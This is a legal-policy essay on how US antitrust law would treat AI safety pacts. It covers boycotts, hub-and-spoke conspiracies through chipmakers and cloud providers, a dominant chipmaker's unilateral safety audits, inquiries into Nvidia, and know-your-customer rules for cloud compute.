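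Supporters might also compare the pact to a sports league, whose members can refuse to play a team that ignores the rules. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college football because teams cannot produce a game unless they agree on rules. But AI companies already sell models without any pact, so a court would have difficulty finding that they need the restraint to offer their product.

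The argument against exclusion is that private companies should not decide who may build AI. Radiant made the same argument about heaters in its brief. It said that if gas burners were liable to explode, the government should regulate them under its power to protect the public, and that a private group should not hold that power, particularly when its members can shelter behind a trade association. Radiant also warned that newcomers would hesitate to invest in a business that their competitors could close, even if the group never used its power again. An AI startup's investors would have the same worry, and the startup might fail even if suppliers never refused it an order.

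The brief was written for a company that wanted damages, but its legal argument is hard to rebut, because the Court has repeatedly refused to let competitors act as regulators. It is less satisfying as policy, because leaving exclusion to the government could mean that nobody stops a reckless developer. The federal government inspects gas pipelines and cities enforce building codes, but President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI development. Still, the collective action problem is only a reason for someone to enforce a pact. It doesn't justify giving that job to the developer's competitors and their suppliers, who might profit from a wrong decision.

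Congress could give a private body the power to exclude developers and require it to act fairly, roughly as it did with stock exchanges. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a nonmember broker, without giving him notice, reasons or a hearing. *Northwest Stationers* explains that this would ordinarily have been illegal per se. Because the securities laws relied on exchanges to police their own members, the Court was willing to allow such orders, but only when the exchange used fair procedures.

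The *Silver* Court could add that condition because the securities statute did not mention antitrust law, so the judges had to decide how much of the Sherman Act it displaced. An express exemption would leave courts less room to add conditions. If Congress wanted a refused developer to receive notice, reasons and a hearing, it would have to write those requirements into the AI statute. The Schiff-Banks bill leaves unclear whether its delay clause permits boycotts.

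## Suppliers or labs that carry safety terms between competitors

Competitors can coordinate without meeting if a supplier or customer they share tells each of them what the others will do. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The shared supplier or customer is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim. The agreement is the hardest part to prove because competitors rarely write it down.

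The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) that a plaintiff who wants the per se rule must show a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. Without one, courts judge the separate vertical contracts under the rule of reason. If a chipmaker puts identical safety terms in its contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, whether it has made three ordinary contracts or organized a conspiracy can depend on what its sales staff told each customer about the other two.

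### How courts infer a rim

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). Interstate dominated film exhibition in several Texas cities. Its manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as addressees. He wanted them to require the cheaper theaters that showed films later to charge a minimum admission price and stop running double features. The distributors largely complied, and at trial they offered only weak evidence to explain why. The Court counted this weak evidence against them and inferred that they had acted together.

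The Court added that the government did not need to prove an agreement among the distributors. It was enough that each distributor knew Interstate had asked the others, knew the plan needed their cooperation, and joined in, according to the opinion as reprinted in the trade paper Harrison's Reports (1939). Federal antitrust agencies still rely on this idea. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes their argument that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct that accepts it, can violate the law without any direct agreement among competitors.

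The evidence against Toys "R" Us was more direct. In 1992 the retailer was losing customers to warehouse clubs such as Costco, which sold the same toys for up to 30 percent less. It persuaded about ten manufacturers to stop selling the clubs the toys it carried. The manufacturers had been reluctant because the clubs were a growing market and any company that pulled out alone would lose sales to its competitors. So a Toys "R" Us executive carried a message from one to the next: "I'll stop if they stop." Toys "R" Us then collected manufacturers' complaints about competitors that were still supplying the clubs. According to the FTC, it threatened to stop buying from those competitors until they complied again.

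Judge Diane Wood (2000), in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, upheld the FTC's finding that at least seven manufacturers, including Mattel and Hasbro, had formed a boycott. Costco's toy sales grew by 51 percent from 1991 to 1993, but fell by 1.6 percent once the boycott took effect. Wood conceded that reasonable people could read the record differently, and one FTC commissioner had thought the evidence of a horizontal agreement too thin, but the appeals court only had to decide whether the FTC's reading was permissible.

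In *United States v. Apple* (2015), the Second Circuit considered a hub that designed its contracts so that each publisher needed the others to sign. Before opening its e-book store in 2010, Apple told six large publishers that it was negotiating with all of them and would launch only if enough of them joined. It sent them nearly identical proposals and assured each one that the others were getting the same terms. Every contract also required the publisher to lower its prices in Apple's store to match any lower price at another retailer.

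That clause gave the publishers a reason to act together. If Apple sold a new book at $12.99, the publisher would keep 70 percent, or about $9. But Amazon was selling such books at $9.99, and if it continued, the publisher would have to match that price in Apple's store and keep only about $7. Each publisher therefore had to take control of Amazon's prices too, which none could do alone.

According to the legal news site JD Supra, the Second Circuit voted two to one to apply the per se rule to Apple itself, although Apple did not compete with the publishers. Bill Baer, who then ran the Antitrust Division, said in the Justice Department's *Second Circuit Affirms Apple's Liability for Per Se Unlawful E-Book Price-Fixing Conspiracy* that a company may not knowingly join such a conspiracy "whatever its specific role". The publishers had also called each other throughout the negotiations, so a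 chipmaker whose customers never spoke to each other would be in a better position than Apple.

### When similar contracts are only similar

In *Dickson v. Microsoft* (2002), software buyers challenged restrictive license terms that Microsoft had agreed with computer makers, including Compaq and Dell. Because the buyers did not allege that the computer makers had agreed with each other, the Fourth Circuit held that "a wheel without a rim is not a single conspiracy" and examined each maker's contract separately. The claim failed because the buyers had not shown that any one contract was likely to harm competition. A chipmaker could likewise argue that its contract with a developer that has a small market share is unlikely to harm competition, but it would be harder to argue this about a contract with OpenAI.

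In *Musical Instruments* (2015), guitar buyers failed to prove a rim, meaning an agreement among the manufacturers themselves. Guitar Center, the largest American retailer of musical instruments, had pressed several manufacturers to set minimum advertised prices, and they did so over several years. The manufacturers also attended the same trade association meetings. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, found that this conduct was equally consistent with each manufacturer independently trying to keep an important customer. Companies may watch and copy their competitors, as long as they have not agreed to do so.

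The case differs from *Toys "R" Us* largely in its evidence. Both retailers were powerful customers that wanted the same thing from all their suppliers. But the FTC had testimony that Toys "R" Us had passed assurances between manufacturers, while the guitar buyers could allege only that the manufacturers had behaved similarly and had opportunities to talk.

### Hotel software in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

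Two recent cases concern software from Cendyn that recommends room prices to hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Las Vegas hotels that guests had sued. The guests had abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, so the court decided only whether each hotel's license for the software restrained trade, and held that it did not. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

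In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a similar suit against Atlantic City hotels to proceed. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The guests alleged that Cendyn combined the hotels' confidential prices and occupancy figures to produce its recommendations, which the hotels accepted 90 percent of the time. The hotels replied that they had adopted Cendyn's software over 14 years and could always override it. Neither point persuaded the court, which looked at how the hotels had used the software together since 2018. The court decided only that the allegations were plausible, and the guests still have to prove them.

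The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Las Vegas guests never alleged that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential data with another, and the Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might have changed if they had. A chipmaker that keeps each customer's plans confidential would therefore have a good argument in either court. The chipmaker may have to satisfy both, because many AI companies have their headquarters in California, in the Ninth Circuit, but are incorporated in Delaware, in the Third.

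*Gibson* would protect a chipmaker less than it protected Cendyn. The court reasoned that pricing software is not an input into hotel rooms and that the licenses left the hotels free to compete. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objected that this reasoning exempted a whole category of contracts from rule-of-reason review. But compute is an input into AI models, and a clause that limits training restricts how a developer competes, so a chipmaker's contracts would probably get that review even without an agreement among the developers.

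The Atlantic City guests also quoted a Cendyn executive who had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". AI companies use the same phrase about safety, and a plaintiff's lawyer would probably quote it against them.

### A chipmaker's clauses in four contracts

Suppose a chipmaker adds two clauses to its contracts with four frontier developers. One requires the developers to protect their models from theft. The other limits each developer to 100 million chip-hours of training per quarter, enough for one run of 10²⁶ operations on H100-class chips but not two. The chipmaker sends out the contracts without mentioning other customers, and each developer signs because it needs the chips. These are parallel vertical contracts with no rim, meaning no agreement among the developers themselves, even if every developer guesses that the others have the same terms.

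Suppose one developer says it will sign if the other three do, and the chipmaker's sales manager calls them and reports back that they will. This is the same kind of message as in *Toys "R" Us*, and it could be enough to prove a rim, meaning an agreement among the developers themselves. In June, Anthropic publicly took a position similar to the first developer's. Such a public statement is not an agreement by itself, but a supplier's private assurance that the others had accepted might complete one.

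Incentives can also be evidence of a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. Suppose the training limit costs a developer $300 million in lost sales if its competitors ignore it. If all four developers observe it, each comes out $30 million ahead because it buys fewer chips. A developer that was free to refuse would sign only if it thought the others were more than about 91 percent likely to sign (300 / 330). Its signature would therefore suggest that somebody had assured it they would. Signing the theft clause wouldn't suggest this, because a developer benefits from protecting its own model whatever its competitors do.

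A chipmaker could instead threaten to cut off any developer that refuses its safety terms. If losing the chips would cost a developer $500 million, it would sign even if it expected to be the only one. Such a threat makes a conspiracy harder to infer, although a dominant supplier that sets terms alone faces other legal problems. Toys "R" Us, usually the manufacturers' most important customer, made a version of this argument. It lost because the manufacturers' internal documents showed that they wanted to depend on it less.

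The chipmaker could also create an antitrust problem by telling one developer that another had booked chips for a large training run in March, because the first developer could then adjust its own schedule. The Third Circuit treated exchanges of confidential information as evidence that can support an inference of collusion, though they are not automatically illegal.

Proving a rim shows only that the developers agreed with each other, and a court would still have to consider what they agreed to. A shared limit on training looks like a joint cut in output, so the court could apply the per se rule. It would probably judge a shared standard for preventing theft under the rule of reason and uphold it.

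### A developer's request to its cloud providers

A developer can also be the hub. If Anthropic accepted the two clauses and then asked Amazon, Google and Microsoft to require them of every other developer, the cloud providers would be the spokes, and any agreement among them would be the rim.

This version is closer to the precedents and probably riskier. Interstate and Toys "R" Us were both customers that asked their suppliers to impose burdens on the customers' competitors. Like the toy manufacturers, the cloud providers would worry about acting alone, because a provider that imposed the training limit by itself would lose business to the other two. If Anthropic told each provider that the others had agreed, a plaintiff would have most of the evidence the FTC had against Toys "R" Us.

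Anthropic could reply that it had accepted the same terms it was asking its competitors to accept, which would help its case. The FTC's *Opinion of the Commission* on Toys "R" Us distinguishes between a company that announces its own terms for dealing with suppliers, which is legal, and one that gets each supplier to refuse to supply its rivals or to treat them worse. But equal terms can still burden a smaller developer more, and Anthropic would be asking for restrictions on other companies' purchases.

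All three providers also train models, so if Anthropic and Google discussed the terms for OpenAI, they would be two competitors discussing a third, and a plaintiff might not need the hub-and-spoke theory. Anthropic would be safer asking Congress to impose the terms, because antitrust law protects lobbying.

### An exemption that leaves out the hub

Suppose Congress exempts only frontier developers, and four of them agree on a training limit through their chipmaker. The chipmaker's liability would depend on how the statute is worded. If the statute makes the agreement itself lawful, the chipmaker can argue that it joined nothing illegal. If the statute only shields developers from liability, the agreement remains illegal and plaintiffs can sue only the chipmaker.

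The chipmaker could then have to pay the full treble damages by itself, after the limit had already reduced its chip sales. A careful lawyer would tell it to stay out, and the developers would lose its records and its power to withhold chips. Under *National Broiler*, the developers might also lose their own exemption if they included the chipmaker.

One answer is that exempt developers could talk to each other directly and would no longer need an intermediary. The chipmaker could just send each customer's records to an auditor at that customer's request. That would work for counting chips, but it would not protect a chipmaker that enforced the limit, because the chipmaker would know about the agreement and help carry it out.

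A developer-only exemption could cover a hub that also develops AI. Google could claim protection for its cloud business because it trains Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft might too. CoreWeave, which only rents out computing power, could not. The exemption would therefore protect the cloud providers with the strongest motive to hold back other developers and leave out those with the weakest. The Schiff-Banks bill avoids this by covering any private entity, though each company would still have to prove its own purpose.

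### Precautions and what they cost

Without an exemption, companies can reduce the risk by removing the facts from which a court would infer a rim.

| Precaution | What a plaintiff loses | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker drafts the terms without its customers | Evidence that competitors wrote their own limits | The people who know the models best have no say |
| No contract depends on who else signs | The bargain "I'll stop if they stop" | Developers will resist any strict limit that might bind them alone |
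| The chipmaker tells no customer who has signed or complied | Proof of assurances | Developers can't see whether others are cheating |
| The chipmaker keeps each customer's plans confidential | Pooled information | Warnings reach other developers later, with less detail |
| Each developer records its own reasons for signing | The argument that only a joint plan explains its decision | Almost none, if the reasons are true |

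These precautions do little to weaken the case for the theft clause, which each developer has reason to accept anyway. But the second and third remove the mutual assurance that would persuade developers to accept the training limit. Taking only some of the precautions may not help either. Toys "R" Us was careful to meet each manufacturer separately, and its written policy ruled out discussion of prices.

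The FTC's order prohibited Toys "R" Us from passing one supplier's complaints, plans or intentions to another. The order was stricter than the general law because the company had already broken that law, and Wood noted that retailers may ordinarily complain to their suppliers about breaches of a legitimate distribution agreement. Still, a developer that suspects a competitor of exceeding the limit would do better to tell a government agency than to ask the chipmaker they share to intervene. The agency may act more slowly, and the training run could be over by then.

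Replacing the chipmaker with an independent auditor does not remove the problem, because an auditor can be a hub too. The Third Circuit quoted former acting FTC chair Maureen Ohlhausen's question about "a guy named Bob" who collects competitors' confidential pricing strategies and tells everyone how to price. She suggested that if Bob may not do that, an algorithm probably may not either. An auditor that collected four developers' training plans and told each how much compute to use would be doing much the same thing as Bob. Checking each developer against a fixed, published standard would be safer, but a fixed limit on compute could be out of date within months as training methods improve.

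## Safety conditions that a dominant supplier imposes alone

A chipmaker can avoid a hub-and-spoke case by writing a safety rule itself and telling each customer nothing about the others. Suppose a company that sells most AI chips announces that it will supply only developers that pass its safety audit. It makes no promises to rival chipmakers and passes no messages between customers. A plaintiff would have a weak boycott claim and would rely mainly on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolization.

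### The freedom to refuse a customer

The chipmaker would rely on the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate, which made soap and toiletries, told dealers what prices to charge and stopped supplying those that charged less. The Court held that a manufacturer may announce such terms in advance and refuse to sell to anyone who ignores them, but only if it does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly.

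The protection also ends when a seller does more than announce its terms and refuse to deal with those who break them. In *United States v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1960), a drug company got wholesalers to cut off discount pharmacies. When one pharmacy chain promised to stop advertising discounts, the company used that promise to get the same commitment from others. The Court found an unlawful combination.

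Selling on fixed terms creates an agreement too. The game company Epic sued Apple over the rules of the iPhone's App Store, and the trial judge held that Apple's standard license was not a "contract" under section 1 because developers could not negotiate it. The Ninth Circuit called this an error in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), because otherwise section 1 would miss restraints imposed by companies that have market power but no monopoly.

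A chipmaker that turns a developer away before any sale can invoke *Colgate*. If it sells the chips under a contract that requires annual audits, it has made a vertical agreement, which a court can review under the rule of reason.

### What counts as monopolization

A section 2 plaintiff has to prove that the defendant has monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competition, and that it gained or kept that power through anticompetitive conduct. Plaintiffs usually show monopoly power with evidence of a large market share and barriers to entry. In *United States of America v. Apple, Inc.*, Neals (2025) noted that courts in the Third Circuit infer monopoly power from a share of 60 percent or more. The Justice Department had alleged that Apple held 65 percent of the smartphone market and 70 percent of the market for more expensive smartphones, which was enough at the opening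 stage.

Whether a chipmaker is dominant could depend on which chips count as part of the market. If it sells 80 of every 100 AI chips on the open market, its share is 80 percent. If the market also includes 40 chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centers, its share is 80 out of 140, or 57 percent.

The standard test for the conduct comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). Microsoft had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible computers, and its licenses stopped computer makers from removing its browser's icon in favor of Netscape's. The test has four steps:

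1. The plaintiff shows that the conduct harmed competition itself, not just a competitor.
2. The company offers a justification, such as a better or cheaper product.
3. The plaintiff can rebut it, for example by showing that it is a pretext.
4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

The court applied these steps to each license term separately. It struck down most of the terms but let Microsoft forbid computer makers from automatically replacing the Windows desktop with their own. A chipmaker would likewise have to justify each clause of its audit separately.

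### Refusing to deal with a rival

Otter Tail Power sold electricity in hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power over its lines. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that these refusals violated section 2 of the Sherman Act. Otter Tail had argued that it would otherwise lose one town after another, but the Court replied that the company had to keep them through better service and lower costs.

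In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains. The company had sold a joint ticket for years with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It ended the joint ticket and refused to sell Highlands lift tickets for its three mountains, even at full price. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5 percent in the 1976–77 season to 11 percent by 1980–81. The Court held that the jury could infer that the larger company had given up sales to weaken a smaller competitor.

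The Court became much more cautious in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). An AT&T customer alleged that Verizon had delayed or mishandled competitors' orders for access to its telephone network. The Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. As Neals recounts, the Court worried that forced sharing discourages investment, makes judges set prices and brings competitors together to negotiate. After *Trinko*, a developer whose chips arrive late would have difficulty winning a section 2 case.

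The Supreme Court distinguished *Trinko* from *Otter Tail*, partly because Otter Tail had refused to sell towns a service it already sold to other customers, while Verizon had created its network-sharing service only because a statute required it. A chipmaker already sells chips to anyone who can pay, so its refusal to supply a developer looks more like Otter Tail's. But Otter Tail competed with the towns to supply the same households, so the comparison is weak unless the chipmaker also competes with the developer it refuses.

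*Aspen Skiing* also fits safety rules badly because the Court treated the defendant's lost ticket sales as evidence of a bad motive. A chipmaker with a sincere safety rule turns away paying customers too, so a judge would need other evidence of motive, such as whether the chipmaker applied the rule to everyone.

### Conditions attached to a sale

Courts can be stricter with a dominant company that attaches conditions to its sales than with one that refuses to deal. Apple asked the court to dismiss the government's case, arguing that it had only refused to share its technology with competitors. Judge Neals held that the refusal-to-deal cases did not apply because the government was challenging restrictions on app developers and iPhone users, such as allegedly making cloud-gaming companies submit every game as a separate app. Apple also argued that it could limit access to its own technology,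 and the judge left that dispute until the parties had exchanged evidence before trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Apple Loses Bid to Dismiss Justice Department Antitrust Suit* (2025).

Treating conditions more strictly than refusals makes sense because the concerns in *Trinko* are mostly about orders to share. A judge who strikes down a condition does not have to set a price or design a new service. A chipmaker therefore has less protection when it sells chips on the condition that the developer avoid a competitor's than when it refuses to sell at all, even though a refusal leaves the developer with fewer options.

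### Security as a justification

The Ninth Circuit considered security as a defense most fully in *Epic*. Apple lets iPhone users install apps only through its App Store, where its employees review them, and Epic wanted to open a competing store. The trial court found that Apple's rules harmed competition. Apple charged a 30 percent commission that it had set without regard to its costs, and its operating margins had exceeded 75 percent for years.

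Apple answered that its rules kept users safe. Epic replied that under *Professional Engineers* safety is a social goal, not a benefit to competition. The *Epic* court disagreed because the engineers had jointly stopped competing and argued that competition was dangerous, whereas Apple was using security to compete with Android. In surveys, 50 to 62 percent of iPhone users considered security and privacy important when buying a device, and those who cared less could buy an Android phone.

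Epic then had to propose a substantially less restrictive rule that would work about as well without costing much more. It pointed to Apple's Macs, which can run software from anywhere but warn users if Apple has not scanned it. The court found that a scan alone would miss things that human reviewers catch, such as a tic-tac-toe game that asks for camera access and health data. Human review would have solved that problem, but Epic had not explained how Apple would then collect payment for its technology.

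The court also required a final weighing of harms and benefits, but expected this to usually just confirm the earlier steps. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* welcomed the requirement but argued that the way the court applied it reduced its value.

A chipmaker would have more trouble than Apple with this defense. Apple's reviews protect the people who buy its phones, whereas an audit of AI developers mainly protects people who will never buy a chip, and most chip buyers would rather avoid it. The chipmaker could say that the audit keeps its hardware from thieves, or that developers can use a passing grade to attract customers, which are both benefits to competition in the *Epic* sense. A limit on how fast customers may train new models is harder to defend, because the chipmaker would have to make the engineers' argument.

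The government's case against Apple could produce a second major ruling on security, since the Justice Department alleges that Apple invokes privacy and security selectively to protect its profits, but the case may settle first. In July 2026, a specially appointed judge let Apple obtain documents from 14 federal agencies for its defense (Mendes, *Apple wins discovery fight over federal agency documents in DOJ case*, 2026). Days later, *Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, reported that the two sides were discussing a settlement and that the court had set no trial date. Apple had already changed several of the practices at issue. In October, Epic worried that a settlement would do nothing to deter Apple, according to AppleInsider's *Vocal developers dismayed at DOJ considering antitrust settlement with Apple* (2026),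 and the parties were still fighting over documents.

### Three versions of a chipmaker's audit

Suppose the chipmaker in the earlier example, which sells only to developers that pass its audit, still has 80 percent of the market after the dispute over which chips count is settled. Whether its condition is lawful under antitrust law then depends on what the audit requires.

In a neutral audit, the chipmaker publishes its tests, applies them equally and has no stake in any developer. A developer that fails loses its main source of chips, which could ruin it. But the developer would struggle to win under section 2, because the chipmaker's refusal to sell sends business to competing chipmakers and so does nothing to preserve the chip monopoly. Under section 1, the developer would first have to show substantial harm to competition among developers as a whole. Few plaintiffs get past this step.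 The *Epic* court cited a count in which judges had decided 90 percent of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 at this step.

If the developer overcame that obstacle, it could propose a certificate from a qualified outside auditor in place of the chipmaker's own inspection. The chipmaker would then need a reason to insist on seeing the developer's plans itself.

State law adds some risk in California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. Apple won on Epic's federal antitrust claims but lost under the state's unfair competition law because it stopped developers from steering users to other ways to pay. The *Epic* court explained that a refusal to deal protected by *Colgate* can also defeat the state claim, but that a plaintiff's failure to prove a federal violation does not defeat it. A published audit followed by a plain refusal to deal is therefore safer than a long contract with many conditions.

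Suppose a chipmaker's safety audit has 40 tests. Developer A, in which the chipmaker owns shares, fails three and receives a waiver, while developer B fails two and receives no chips. The waiver is strong evidence that safety was a pretext. In a brief in *Epic*, the digital rights group EFF (2022) argued that a security rationale deserves no weight when a company applies its rules inconsistently. The Ninth Circuit did not go that far, but an unexplained waiver would hurt the chipmaker at the third step of the *Microsoft* test.

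B still has to reach the third step. Monopolization requires a monopoly, and attempted monopolization requires a dangerous probability of gaining one. If A has 20 percent of the market for AI models, B probably couldn't prove either, however unfair the audit was. B would have a stronger case under the rule of reason if it could show that A bargained for the favorable treatment when A sold the shares.

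The chipmaker's legal position would be much worse if it trained leading models itself, because it would then be withholding chips from a direct competitor while selling them to others, as Otter Tail did with electricity.

In another version of the audit condition, the chipmaker requires every approved developer to train only on its hardware, because only its chips contain a meter that auditors can read. This version is the most likely to be illegal because it directly protects the chipmaker's monopoly.

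Suppose a competing chipmaker sells $10 billion of chips a year, half of them to developers that accept the condition. Its sales fall to $5 billion. If it spends $2 billion a year designing new chips, that cost rises from 20 to 40 percent of revenue, and it may have to raise its prices or fall behind. The D.C. Circuit said in *Microsoft* that plaintiffs under section 1 usually have to show that exclusive contracts close off roughly 40 or 50 percent of a market, but that a monopolist can violate section 2 by closing off a smaller share. The Clayton Act of 1914 also restricts sales of goods on condition that the buyer avoid a competitor's goods. This covers chips but not cloud computing, which is a service.

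The meter would be a poor excuse for refusing competitors' chips. In *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936), IBM had leased its tabulating machines on the condition that customers use only its punch cards, arguing that bad cards would cause errors. The Supreme Court answered that IBM could tell customers what quality of card the machines needed. The chipmaker could likewise publish a specification for the meter and accept any chip that met it. If no competitor could build such a chip for several years, the chipmaker would have a better excuse only during that time.

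### The inquiries into Nvidia

Nvidia is the obvious candidate for such an audit, and the Justice Department is already examining how it treats customers. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes three lines of inquiry.

| Subject | What officials are examining | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's general conduct | Its deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including any pressure on buyers | Began under President Biden and still open in late October 2026 |
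| License with Groq, a chip startup | Whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid a merger review | Reported in September 2026 |
| Purchase of Hugging Face | Whether Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI and could use it to hurt rivals | Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027 |

In the Groq deal, Nvidia licensed the startup's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company. Stan puts the price at $20 billion, while *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives $17 billion. In November, *Semafor: US-Justiz ermittelt auch kartellrechtlich gegen Nvidia* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a report of three Justice Department proceedings that might involve Nvidia, only one of which was described as an antitrust investigation. France and China have also opened proceedings.

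These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources and describe inquiries, not lawsuits, so they are no evidence that Nvidia broke the law. But a company under investigation for pressuring buyers would take a risk by imposing a new condition on them, even a neutral one. Nvidia is also moving closer to its customers' business. Stan reports that it has expanded into models and was discussing taking over Reflection AI, which makes open models, or investing more in it. The further Nvidia expands into models, the more a developer that fails its audit can present itself as a competitor.

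### Whether a supplier acting alone needs an exemption

Much of this counts against exempting suppliers that act alone. A neutral audit is probably legal already. The biased audit and the ban on rival chips carry more legal risk, but Congress has little reason to protect either. An exemption would mainly spare the chipmaker the cost and uncertainty of defending a neutral audit in court. The chipmaker could instead ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter, which states whether the division intends to challenge a planned practice. Others could still sue, but a favorable letter would show that the government had reviewed the audit without objecting.

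The Schiff-Banks bill would offer a dominant chipmaker little help, because it protects only acts by "2 or more" entities, and a chipmaker that refuses to sell acts alone. A contract with an approved developer has two parties, but the developer mostly wants chips and could easily fail the bill's purpose test. The chipmaker might then lose its protection too.

Congress could close the gap by extending the exemption to a single company's acts. But that would give a monopolist a defense to section 2 based on its purpose, and the bill does not weigh the harm to competition. The chipmaker could then try to defend even its ban on rival chips by showing that it sincerely believed its meter improved safety. A narrower clause could cover only audits that are public, applied equally and open to any brand of chip, but such audits need protection least.

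The better argument for including suppliers is that a developer may simply go elsewhere if one chipmaker requires an audit or one cloud provider refuses service, while suppliers that refuse together face the law of boycotts. An audit required by a single seller has real force only when its chips are nearly impossible to replace. That company would then decide which safety tests matter for the whole industry, although it sells hardware and may know little about the dangers of a particular model.

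A dominant supplier could also drop the safety conditions it imposes alone. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive within two months of signing the White House accord for the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. A successor could end a voluntary audit on the day they took over, and no developer, regulator or competing chipmaker would have a contract or a law to prevent it.

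## Cloud customer checks: ordered by government or agreed by industry

American banks have a legal duty to check who their customers are, and since 2021 federal officials have tried to impose a similar duty on cloud providers. A legal duty would outlast a change of chief executive. It would also remove most of the need for providers to make agreements with each other, and those agreements are the source of the antitrust risk. But the government has so far concentrated on customers with ties to China, so an American developer that stays outside a safety agreement faces only the checks that each provider chooses to make.

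### A scheme modeled on banking

In 2023, no American cloud provider had to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made an early, detailed proposal for the Commerce Department to require such checks above a threshold of compute. The threshold would at first be near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, covering only a handful of models, and officials would revise it as training methods improved.

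Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would collect its incorporation papers, tax number and list of directors. The provider would also identify the customer's beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least 25 percent of it) and ask what the compute was for. It would then track the customer's chip-hours, with alerts at perhaps 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and look for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those whose funding could not be traced. The government could order the provider to cut a customer off.

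Egan and Heim expected the cost of customer checks to be low because few customers would qualify. The history of banking is less encouraging. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Banks also largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, but customers became more evasive. Some split their transactions into smaller ones because banks had to report those above $10,000. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

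### What the government has ordered so far

The Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models capable of assisting cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues suggested extending the checks to domestic customers training frontier models.

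IBM supported the proposal's aims but wanted more consultation, FedScoop reported. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the Commerce Department had not explained what an adequate program would look like. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that cloud providers would hold scanned identity documents, which hackers would try to steal. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting in January 2025, and the policy database AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted.

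For years, export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that the controls did not cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change that, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled chips directly. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee.

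Commerce then acted under its existing power over the chips themselves. Since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which measures the combined speed of the chips. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision counts as 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 such chips. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

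Some exporters must also ensure that their customers screen their own customers. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), a company that wants Commerce to consider a sale of Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China must certify that the buyer will screen out unauthorized remote users. The company must also list remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other places.

None of these measures requires American cloud providers to ask American developers for any information. California's legislature tried to fill that gap in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

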